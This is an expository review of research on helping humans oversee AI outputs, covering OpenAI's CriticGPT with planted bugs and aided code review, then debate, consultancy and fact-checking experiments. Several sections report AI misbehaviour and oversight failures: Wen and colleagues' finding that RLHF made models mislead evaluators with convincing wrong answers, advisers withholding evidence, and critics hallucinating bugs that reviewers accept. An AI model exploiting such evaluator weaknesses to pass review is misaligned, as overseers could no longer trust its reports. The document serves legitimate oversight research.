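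People also make the mistake of checking only the beginning of the path. The task comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students. Of these, 33 had help from an older OpenAI model, which often made this mistake itself. Only 12% of the participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it, but that is about four people in each group, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Participants who wrote insecure solutions also trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones, so the people who most needed a critique may have been the least likely to look for one.

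CriticGPT's other comments on the "/safedir" program were weaker. One was that the function could only read files, although the task had not mentioned writing to them. Another was that error messages might reveal sensitive details. CriticGPT then wrote that all these issues had to be addressed, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that it had overstated them. An evaluator reading this critique would have to pick out one serious problem from several comments written in the same urgent tone.

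### Planting the bugs

For much of the training data, an evaluator put a bug into ChatGPT's answer. In one example, a function is supposed to return a list of n empty lists, and the original code creates each of them separately. The evaluator changed this to `[[]] * n`. The new version prints the same result, but it repeats a single list n times, so an item later added to the first list appears in all of them.

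The evaluator then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. This description recorded what was wrong and served as an example of a good critique.

To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers gave evaluators a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for themselves. The rule removed easy bugs but kept many that a critic could find. If a critic caught a certain bug 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, it would catch the bug in all three attempts 73% of the time, and the evaluator would then have to write a trickier one. A bug that the critic caught half the time would pass the test 88% of the time.

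The evaluators tried to plant bugs that ordinary ChatGPT would miss, and later ones that an early version of CriticGPT would miss. Many bugs were in the data partly because ChatGPT had missed them at least once, which probably put it at some disadvantage when the researchers compared its critiques with CriticGPT's on planted bugs.

The average lengths and total sizes of the training texts imply that there were about 7,300 altered answers with three model-written critiques each, and about 5,700 unaltered answers with four each. By this count, altered code made up 56% of the answers, although McAleese and colleagues described it as the large majority of their training data. People would have had about 45,000 critiques to rate, similar to the 41,724 judgements of helpfulness in the 2022 project. The researchers did not report how long it took to plant bugs or rate critiques, so the human time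 spent building CriticGPT is unknown.

### Why known bugs made ratings more consistent

After planting a bug, the evaluator rated three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug. They used a scale from 1 to 7 for each of these questions:

- Did the critique point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
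- Did it contain at least one hallucinated bug?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

Separate questions were useful because a critique can be good in some ways and bad in others. A critique that identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim is arguably much more useful than one that makes two minor but true complaints.

Several of these questions are hard to answer without a known bug. A critique might claim that an obscure library function fails on empty input, which an evaluator who does not know the library would struggle to check. If the critique missed something worse, the evaluator would have to find that bug to notice the omission. With a planted bug, the evaluator can compare the critique with the bug's description to see whether it found the problem.

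Evaluators agreed more often about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when a description of the bug was available.

Consistent ratings matter for training because a reward model learns little from evaluators who contradict one another. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics were much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected that noisier ratings had produced a poorer reward model. But leaving out the altered code may also have reduced the training data, and GPT-4 rather than people judged the critiques in this comparison.

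Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2022 and 2024 projects, had explained in an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the reasoning behind planted flaws. He wanted tests that used real tasks, were too difficult for people to judge unaided and had known answers. Planting a flaw in a real answer meets the last two requirements, even though they seem to conflict.

A member of the audience objected that a model might learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of flaws. Leike agreed that planted flaws should resemble natural ones and that this could be hard to achieve. McAleese and colleagues partly tested for the problem with the classifiers described in the previous section and found no easily detected sign of tampering. But a related problem did appear after RLHF, as the critic had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rarer among planted bugs than among ChatGPT's natural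 mistakes.

### What the training changed

The reward model for CriticGPT's RLHF was trained on the evaluators' overall rankings. CriticGPT started from the same pretrained model as ChatGPT, but its further training used less computing power. Comparing the two therefore mainly shows the effect of the kind of training each received.

McAleese and colleagues also trained smaller critics, some with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and critic training improved models of every size. The researchers roughly extrapolated that an ordinary version of ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT at finding planted bugs. That would be a large reduction in compute, but it may not hold for other kinds of bugs, because CriticGPT was trained on planted ones.

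On natural bugs, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also write less comprehensive critiques, because RLHF had made it cautious. However, ChatGPT had received much more training. CriticGPT made fewer false claims and wrote more comprehensive critiques than a version of ChatGPT that the researchers trained with a similar amount of data and effort.

### Searching among 28 critiques

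The researchers added a search called Force Sampling Beam Search to make the cautious critic more thorough. It takes more computing power but no extra human time.

CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search begins by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, so CriticGPT has to choose a passage and say what is wrong with it. CriticGPT writes four versions, and the reward model selects the best two. The program then removes the ending of both critiques and inserts another opening marker, which forces CriticGPT to comment on something else. CriticGPT writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats for four rounds in total. The first round produces four critiques and each later round eight, for a total of 28.

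The program then chooses the critique with the highest value of:

reward score + b × number of highlighted passages

Here b is a bonus for each passage that the critique highlights as a problem. In the following invented example, the search has found three candidates:

| Critique | Highlighted passages | Reward score | Total if b = 0.1 | Total if b = 0.2 | Total if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
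| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
| Long | 6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | **2.9** |

The bonus, b, determines how much the reward score can fall for each additional complaint. The medium critique has two more complaints than the short one and scores 0.3 points lower, a drop of 0.15 per complaint, so it is chosen over the short one once b exceeds 0.15. The long critique is chosen only when b is above 0.4. It has the best chance of including the bug that matters, but its low reward score suggests that some of its complaints are false or trivial.

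McAleese and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. A larger bonus made critiques more comprehensive but also increased nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The standard version of CriticGPT used the four-passage setting. When they applied the same search to ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but still contained more spurious complaints than CriticGPT's.

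Adjusting this balance without retraining the critic is useful, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training other models. False complaints take evaluators time to check and may lead them to reject good code, while missed bugs may lead them to reward bad code. Finding the best balance would require collecting a separate set of aided judgements at each setting and training a model on each set, which the researchers considered prohibitively expensive.

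### Reviewing code with and without the critic

The main tests used two sets of programs, one with planted bugs held out of training and one with natural bugs. The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier evaluator had scored low, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. These bugs were less severe and easier to find, which is unsurprising because a person had already found them all.

Evaluators from the group that helped train ChatGPT reviewed the programs and wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals or decline a task, and they declined 4% of tasks. The paper mentions no time limit for these reviews. For some reviews, the answer box already contained CriticGPT's critique, and the reviewer could keep, edit or delete its comments and add others. Different evaluators, who had the description of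 the known bug, then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Unaided reviewers | Reviewers aided by CriticGPT | CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive critiques | Fewest | More | About as many as aided reviewers |
| Critiques with hallucinated bugs or nitpicks | Fewest | Between the other two | Most |
| Win rate against unaided reviewers, natural bugs | – | 60.4% | 62.8% |

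CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than unaided reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that unaided reviewers made fewer comments, even though they spent a long time on each program. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were difficult. The researchers thought there were surely people who would outperform the models, but these reviewers were typical of those who supplied judgements for ChatGPT's training.

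Reviewers who were given CriticGPT's critique commonly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them. They edited comments less often and rarely added their own. This explains most of the pattern in the table. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's because they were largely the same critiques with some of the bad comments removed. Reviewers usually missed the bugs that CriticGPT had missed, a possibility that the 2022 summary experiment had also left open.

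The search can reduce CriticGPT's false claims by making its critiques shorter, but shorter critiques miss more bugs. Reviewers aided by CriticGPT achieved a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than the model alone did at any setting, because they could delete false comments and keep true ones.

It can take expertise to tell a real bug from a hallucinated one. One program encrypts a message but ignores a tag that would reveal whether someone had changed the message in transit. CriticGPT pointed this out, and Perry and colleagues had also counted it as a security mistake. CriticGPT also warned that the program had imported its encryption library under the wrong name and so risked a clash with an outdated library. McAleese and colleagues noted that at least one comment on the program described a hallucinated bug, and the warning about the name is more likely to be the false one.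 A reviewer who knows Python but has never used the library would have little reason to doubt either comment, since both sound equally technical.

Reviewers did not catch all of the model's false claims. Critiques written with the model's help contained more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than those by people working alone, even though reviewers could run the code to check. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that people sometimes made mistaken judgements after seeing hallucinated bugs.

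As in the 2022 experiment, the tests cannot show how often aided reviewers would reject a sound answer. In ordinary use, many programs contain no severe bug. A critic that makes four complaints on average will often criticize those programs too, and its false alarms could do more harm there than on code that always has a real problem.

McAleese and colleagues also reported no comparison of the time people took with and without CriticGPT, though they provided evidence that people wrote better critiques with it. Its help could have saved time or added to it, depending on whether reviewers still read the whole program. At 50 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take more than 800 hours, so even a modest change in either direction would matter.

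### What a 60% win rate means

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reported that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Some press reports instead gave 60 percent as the size of the improvement. heise online's *CriticGPT* reported that people with CriticGPT performed 60 percent better, and later referred to a 60 percent improvement in avoiding errors.

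Critiques by aided reviewers had a win rate of 60.4% in evaluators' comparisons with critiques by unaided reviewers, counting a tie as half a win. The win rate would have been 50% if help had made no difference. It measures how often the aided critique was better, but not by how much, so it does not show that aided reviewers were 60% better at finding bugs, which would mean finding 16 bugs instead of ten.

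Because of ties, a win rate of about 60% can describe different results. Out of 100 comparisons, the aided critique could win 50, lose 29 and tie 21, or win 60, lose 39 and tie one.

McAleese and colleagues also expressed preferences as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one side has a win rate of p, its advantage in Elo points is:

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 60.4% is equivalent to an advantage of about 73 Elo points, and CriticGPT's 62.8% when working alone is equivalent to about 91. A chess player with a 73-point advantage would be the favorite, but the result of a game would still be uncertain. On planted bugs, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, an advantage of over 240 points. The model's advantage was much smaller on natural bugs, which people find easier and are closer to the mistakes evaluators see in practice.

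The 60.4% win rate for aided critiques has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points in each direction, based on a 69% confidence interval. The usual 95% interval would be wider, from about 56% to 65%, so evaluators almost certainly preferred the aided critiques. The data do not show whether CriticGPT was better alone or with a person, since the 2.4-point difference between the two win rates could easily be due to chance.

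Evaluators also judged the quality of a critique, including its style, rather than the accuracy of a verdict on the code. Reviewers in this experiment did not have to say whether a program was good enough or which of two programs was better, which are the judgements usually used to train a reward model.

### Mistakes in answers already rated flawless

A serious limitation of the main test was that people had already noticed all of its natural bugs, whereas help is most valuable for mistakes that people overlook. McAleese and colleagues looked for such mistakes in answers that a first evaluator had rated "flawless", drawn from a large part of ChatGPT's training data. Most of these answers did not involve code, so this also tested whether the critic was useful outside the field it had trained in.

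CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer without using the search. Whenever it reported a problem, an evaluator reviewed the answer again with the critique available. In 24% of these reviews, the evaluator indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, other evaluators reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques and gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them.

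The 24% and 6% figures come from different groups of answers. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably contained more mistakes to begin with. Evaluators might have marked down more than 6% of these even without reading the critiques, so the critiques may not have made them four times as likely to notice a mistake.

Suppose CriticGPT flags 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Evaluators with critiques would mark down 24% of those, or 60 answers. Evaluators without critiques would have to review all 1,000 and would mark down 6%, also 60, so the critic would not have increased the number of mistakes found. If it flagged 500 answers instead, evaluators would mark down 120, twice as many as without it. McAleese and colleagues did not report what share of answers CriticGPT flagged.

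A fairer test would have a second group review the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If that group also marked down nearly 24%, CriticGPT would have helped mainly by choosing which answers to recheck, whereas a much lower rate would mean the critiques themselves made the difference. Even then, some evaluators might have lowered a rating because a critique was persuasive rather than correct, and there was no ground truth to check these answers against.

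A critic can also help by selecting which answers people check. At these rates, evaluators would find one substantially flawed answer for about every four that CriticGPT flagged, compared with one for every 17 in an ordinary second review. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, evaluators were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer hallucinated problems. This is probably the project's clearest indication that a critic could save human time, though the saving comes from reviewing fewer answers, and nobody measured how long each review took.

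### Choosing between solutions to hard problems

The most direct test of accuracy gave a negative result. McAleese and colleagues used problems like those in programming competitions, where automatic tests can establish whether a solution works. Evaluators saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Some evaluators also saw a model-written critique of each solution.

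Unaided evaluators became much less accurate as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for critiques to help. Accuracy was slightly higher with critiques, but the difference was so small that it could easily have been due to chance.

McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computing power compared with the model it was checking. ChatGPT could rarely solve the hardest problems, so they had generated many solutions to each until they had one that worked and one that did not. The critic had only one attempt to explain what was wrong with a solution. If a model needs 100 attempts to write a correct program, a critic of similar ability may not recognize that program, or find the bug in a plausible but wrong one, on its first try. The researchers did not test whether more attempts by the critic would have helped.

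Any of several other differences from the main tests could have contributed. The critic was an early version without the search. Evaluators had less than half the time an ordinary review typically takes, and they could not run the program to confirm a reported bug. An evaluator who has to trace the program by hand may be no better at confirming a real bug than at rejecting an imaginary one.

The result therefore does not show that the finished CriticGPT would have failed on the same problems under better conditions. But this was the only experiment in the project that compared people's verdicts with a ground truth for the whole answer, and it found no reliable gain. The main tests measured whether critiques mentioned known bugs. A reviewer can write a more comprehensive critique and still be unable to tell which of two programs works, especially if the critiques of both programs list several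 problems and the reviewer cannot tell which are real.

McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more useful as critics improved, because it measures accuracy directly and people clearly need help with it.

### Short programs and untested training data

The programs in the main experiments were short. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% of them were under 660. The programs had no connections to other files, whereas professional programmers often have to work out how a change in one file affects several others. The critic also attached each comment to a particular passage, but some real bugs arise from an interaction between distant parts of a program that each look correct alone. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate these bugs. Wu and colleagues had found a similar problem with novels, where a theme could depend on details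 too minor to appear in any chapter summary.

CriticGPT also gave only one round of comments. The researchers thought this might be much weaker than a discussion in which the evaluator could ask for an explanation or two models argued about whether a bug was real.

The study's largest gap was that, as in 2022, the researchers did not test whether training a model on aided judgements would improve it. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

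They pointed out that people's scattered mistakes partly cancel out in training, but evaluators who all use the same critic may all start making its mistakes. For example, if a critic regularly criticized a safe way of opening files, many evaluators could mark down code that used it, and the reward model would then learn to score that code lower. Evaluators could catch more bugs on average while introducing a consistent error.

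OpenAI did not release the dataset, so outside researchers could not look for such patterns in the reviews. In June 2024, the company announced that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its process for collecting human judgements. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, later described CriticGPT as an influence on OpenAI's automated code reviewer. They wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz helped develop both systems.

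## Tests of assisted judges on questions with known answers, 2022 to 2026

An evaluator can find more flaws in an answer and still reach the wrong verdict on it. In the 2024 test with competition programs, for instance, critiques did not reliably help people choose the program that worked. Several groups have measured verdicts by giving people questions with known answers and counting how many they get right with and without help. Help raised accuracy by over 20 percentage points in some experiments, but in others it made no difference or left people less accurate than the model they were consulting.

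### Consulting an unreliable model

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simple kind of help, letting people chat with a model before answering. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants must get good answers from the model without asking an expert, and the researchers use expert knowledge only to score the results.

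Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Every question had four options. Participants had five minutes for each story question, which was not enough to read the whole story, while the model had the full text.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
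|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People consulting the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These gains are large, but each column is based on four people. The researchers had excluded the best unaided performer from each group of five, because someone who outperforms the model does not fit the design. Those two had scored 84% and 89% alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether help is useful to strong evaluators. Participants also became overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

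People could have made much of the gain on exam questions without judging the model's answers, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. A person who knows 43 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest will get about 57 right. If the model is right on 57% of the questions the person doesn't know, accepting its answers there brings the total to about 75. That is almost exactly the score people got with the model's help, although the model would probably do somewhat worse than 57% on questions that people find hard.

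Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found some support for this explanation when they reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias*. People who answered exam questions correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered wrongly. A replication showed the same pattern. Hard questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but those conversations clearly did not correct many wrong answers. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference. Participants there described asking the model for a quotation and looking it up in the story, a check that the exam questions did not allow.

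### Arguments for both answers

Two other experiments from 2022 tested whether people answer better after reading arguments for both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for either the right or a wrong answer to a QuALITY question and chose supporting quotations. They earned a bonus when readers chose their side. The 194 readers, all crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the story and the two answers.

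Readers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. The quotations also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54, while readers who also had the arguments took 57.

The arguments might have failed because neither side replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also chose the 16 best of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more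 often and the difference in wrong answers disappeared. None of the effects of the arguments was statistically significant.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In later experiments, judges could not read the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, acted as debaters and judges. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers and could show the judge short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

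Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter. When the adviser in a consultancy argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted that answer 40% of the time, often because the adviser had withheld the evidence that would have settled the question. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence.

Judges also had to say how sure they were, and received a score for each session:

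score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and answers 50-50 scores −1. A judge loses 0.07 points for being 95% sure of the right answer and 4.3 for being 95% sure of the wrong one. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. By this demanding measure, debate was only slightly better than answering 50-50 at once. Consultancy was worse, mainly because sessions averaged four rounds and each extra round lowered the score.

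When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were about as accurate in debates (78%) as in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer, and judges were right in 87% of those cases.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one trained judges read three-round transcripts about QuALITY stories. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. Judges were right 94% of the time on the roughly two-thirds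 of questions where they were at least 75% sure.

The size of debate's advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Someone who always trusted the consultant would be right on exactly half the questions, far less often than someone who trusted a typical model. The 28-point gain over people who had seen nothing is also unsurprising, because the debates included quotations from the story. Neither study gave human judges the quotations alone, the condition in which Parrish and colleagues' readers had done best. These experiments are therefore good evidence that an opponent protects judges against a misleading adviser, but weaker evidence that arguments add much to the quotations.

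*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Many people already had opinions about this subject, whereas judges in tests with unfamiliar stories had no initial reason to prefer either answer. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single AI. The single adviser reduced accuracy most among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

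### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Ordinary training can accidentally have an effect similar to telling a consultant to argue for the wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to QuALITY story questions and programming problems were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them correct more often. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

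People might have caught more of these errors with more time, though paid evaluation work normally has time limits. Assistance that helps people evaluate a model's answers before RLHF may also be less effective afterward.

In experiments where models acted as judges, Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Selecting for more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because wrong arguments improved more than right ones. This is encouraging for debate, though the debaters had been trained in ways that encourage honesty and could check each other's quotations.

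### How false critiques can cancel the benefit of true ones

Over-reliance means trusting help more than it deserves. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit of the help depends on how often the help is right and how well people can tell when it is wrong.

In an invented example, an evaluator working alone judges 70 of 100 answers correctly. A critic model then reports a serious flaw in every one of them. Sixty of these critiques are correct and 40 are false. The evaluator accepts 90% of the correct critiques and so rightly rejects 54 flawed answers. The total then depends on how many false critiques the evaluator also accepts:

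| False critiques accepted | Flawed answers rightly rejected | Sound answers rightly approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| 60% | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| 80% | 54 | 8 | 62 |

The same critic raises accuracy by 12 points or lowers it by eight. In general, if c is the share of critiques that are correct, a is the share of correct critiques that the evaluator accepts, and f is the share of false ones accepted, then:

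accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − f)

If a critic is right 80% of the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of its correct critiques, the evaluator would be right 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) even after accepting every false critique, which is still better than 70%. But someone who accepted all the critiques without reading them would be right 80% of the time. To beat that, the evaluator must reject more than eight false critiques in every 100 critiques, because they also wrongly reject eight correct ones.

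Human evaluators have more difficulty improving on a critic's accuracy as the critic gets better. If 95 of 100 critiques are correct, an evaluator who dismisses a tenth of the correct ones and catches every false one loses 9.5 correct verdicts and gains only five. The final verdicts would then be less accurate than if the evaluator had accepted every critique.

### Nine seconds per screenshot

In *Experiment Report*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025) asked 276 people, nearly all with gaming experience, to identify defects in 40 video game screenshots, such as missing textures or objects passing through walls. Each person judged ten screenshots without help, ten with GPT-4o's description and list of defects, ten with background information, and ten with both. The background information included the game's design documents and explanations of possible defects.

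Participants earned 62.7% of the available points with the AI's help and 41.3% without it. Adding background information to the AI's help raised this only slightly, to 64.4%. The effect changed completely when the AI was wrong:

| AI output | Person alone | With AI | With AI and background information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded error | 41% | 68% | 69% |
| Right description, wrong verdict | 37% | 52% | 55% |
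| Wrong verdict | 32% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrong description and wrong verdict | 31% | 10% | 18% |

In the second row, participants did better with the AI even though its verdict was wrong, apparently because an accurate description of the scene gave them something to judge for themselves.

Participants spent about nine seconds on each of the 40 screenshots, so they had little time to question what the AI reported. They also went through the conditions in a set order, and practice may account for part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues did not report times for each condition, so it is unclear whether the AI made people faster.

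### Knowing that the model is usually right

Game testers did not know how reliable the AI was, but many evaluators have some idea of how good a model is. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and tested whether people could do better than the model.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave a first answer, chatted with an OpenAI model and then gave a final answer, spending about seven minutes in total. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, got three of the four right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

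Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterward, but this was significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model's direct answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also missed about 103 questions on which the model was right. The net loss of about 31 out of 768 questions accounts for the four-point gap between their accuracy and the model's.

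In 40 of the 72 successes, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat. A model that contradicted itself less often would give people fewer clues to the right answer.

Participants who had read arguments for both sides were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The arguments did improve accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

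The second study gave people much better conditions. Each of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so roughly 1,700 hours of research produced no improvement over accepting its answers.

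The list of questions may not have been good enough. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. In the first group, participants with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. The researchers offered a later group $15 for each correct answer, and the disadvantage disappeared.

### The case for confirmation bias

The freelancers usually became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, and even with the $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. The freelancers initially thought GPT-4 was probably right. When they confirmed one of the claims in its explanation, they may have taken this as a reason to trust its conclusion too.

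One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. It asked which of two sentences was the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in only one word, which according to GPT-4 meant "weep" in one and "scream" in the other. But one of GPT-4's suggestions was to check whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both sentences began with those words, so someone who looked them up would have confirmed part of the explanation without learning which translation was better.

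Online sources could also have misled people on the same questions that misled GPT-4. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, so seeing the answers apparently did not lower overall accuracy, though it may have changed which questions people got wrong. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored below 60%.

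Evaluators can often guess the model's answer, so hiding it may not prevent the bias. For example, a person checking whether a capable model follows its instructions safely may already expect that it does. Recchia and colleagues argue that new kinds of help should have to work better than simply asking a model which side it favors and why. As of July 2025, they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any had done so.

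### Showing evidence and hiding the verdict

Hiding an assistant's verdict is one way to keep people from deferring to it too readily. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that evaluators might always defer to an assistant that gave them a persuasive explanation. Later that year, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which parts of an assistant's work to show to people checking facts.

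The task was to decide whether a sentence from a response by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The assistant split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of confidence.

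On 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual evaluators 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the runs agreed, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of evaluators was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these 280 to people and accepting the assistant's verdict on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people judging only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

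The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, with an average of 72 people per condition. Only one significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. Search results alone had no clear effect, so the improvement seems to have come from the selected quotations.

The researchers also separated the sentences on which the assistant's verdict was right from those on which it was wrong, even when evaluators had not seen it. With quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the first kind and from 61.5% to 64.0% on the second, where the change was too small to be significant. (The two unaided rates average about 67%, a little below the reported 69.3%, so the overall gain was between four and six points.)

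People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the assistant was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people working alone. A fall from 61.5% to about 39% on those sentences would cancel the benefit. Showing people two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed their accuracy. This condition had twice as much text as the next longest, and evaluators may have ignored it.

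In a further round, 264 people judged the uncertain sentences with quotations, and their majority votes were right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the assistant's confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study. However, the researchers compared this with unaided votes from the first round, and earlier participants could return, so practice may explain some of the gain.

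By the last round, practice had raised unaided evaluators' accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer gave evaluators a significant advantage on the uncertain sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues concluded that developers would need to keep adjusting the help as evaluators improve.

The study is less informative about how help affects speed. People judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and about 14 in the second, when most of them had help. But the second round contained only sentences that the assistant found difficult, which may be why people were slower.

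### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

Whether people can improve on a model may depend more on whether they know different things than on whether their scores are similar. If a person and a model tend to fail on different questions, a good way of choosing between their answers can improve on both. The fact-checking study also fits a simpler explanation, that people can improve on a model only if it is not much better than they are, because people added most on the sentences that the assistant judged poorly. The other results fit this explanation less well. On timed story questions, the best-prompted model outscored people by 18 points, yet people consulting a model did better than either. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people with web access were nearly as accurate as GPT-4, but seeing its answer still did not enable them to beat it.

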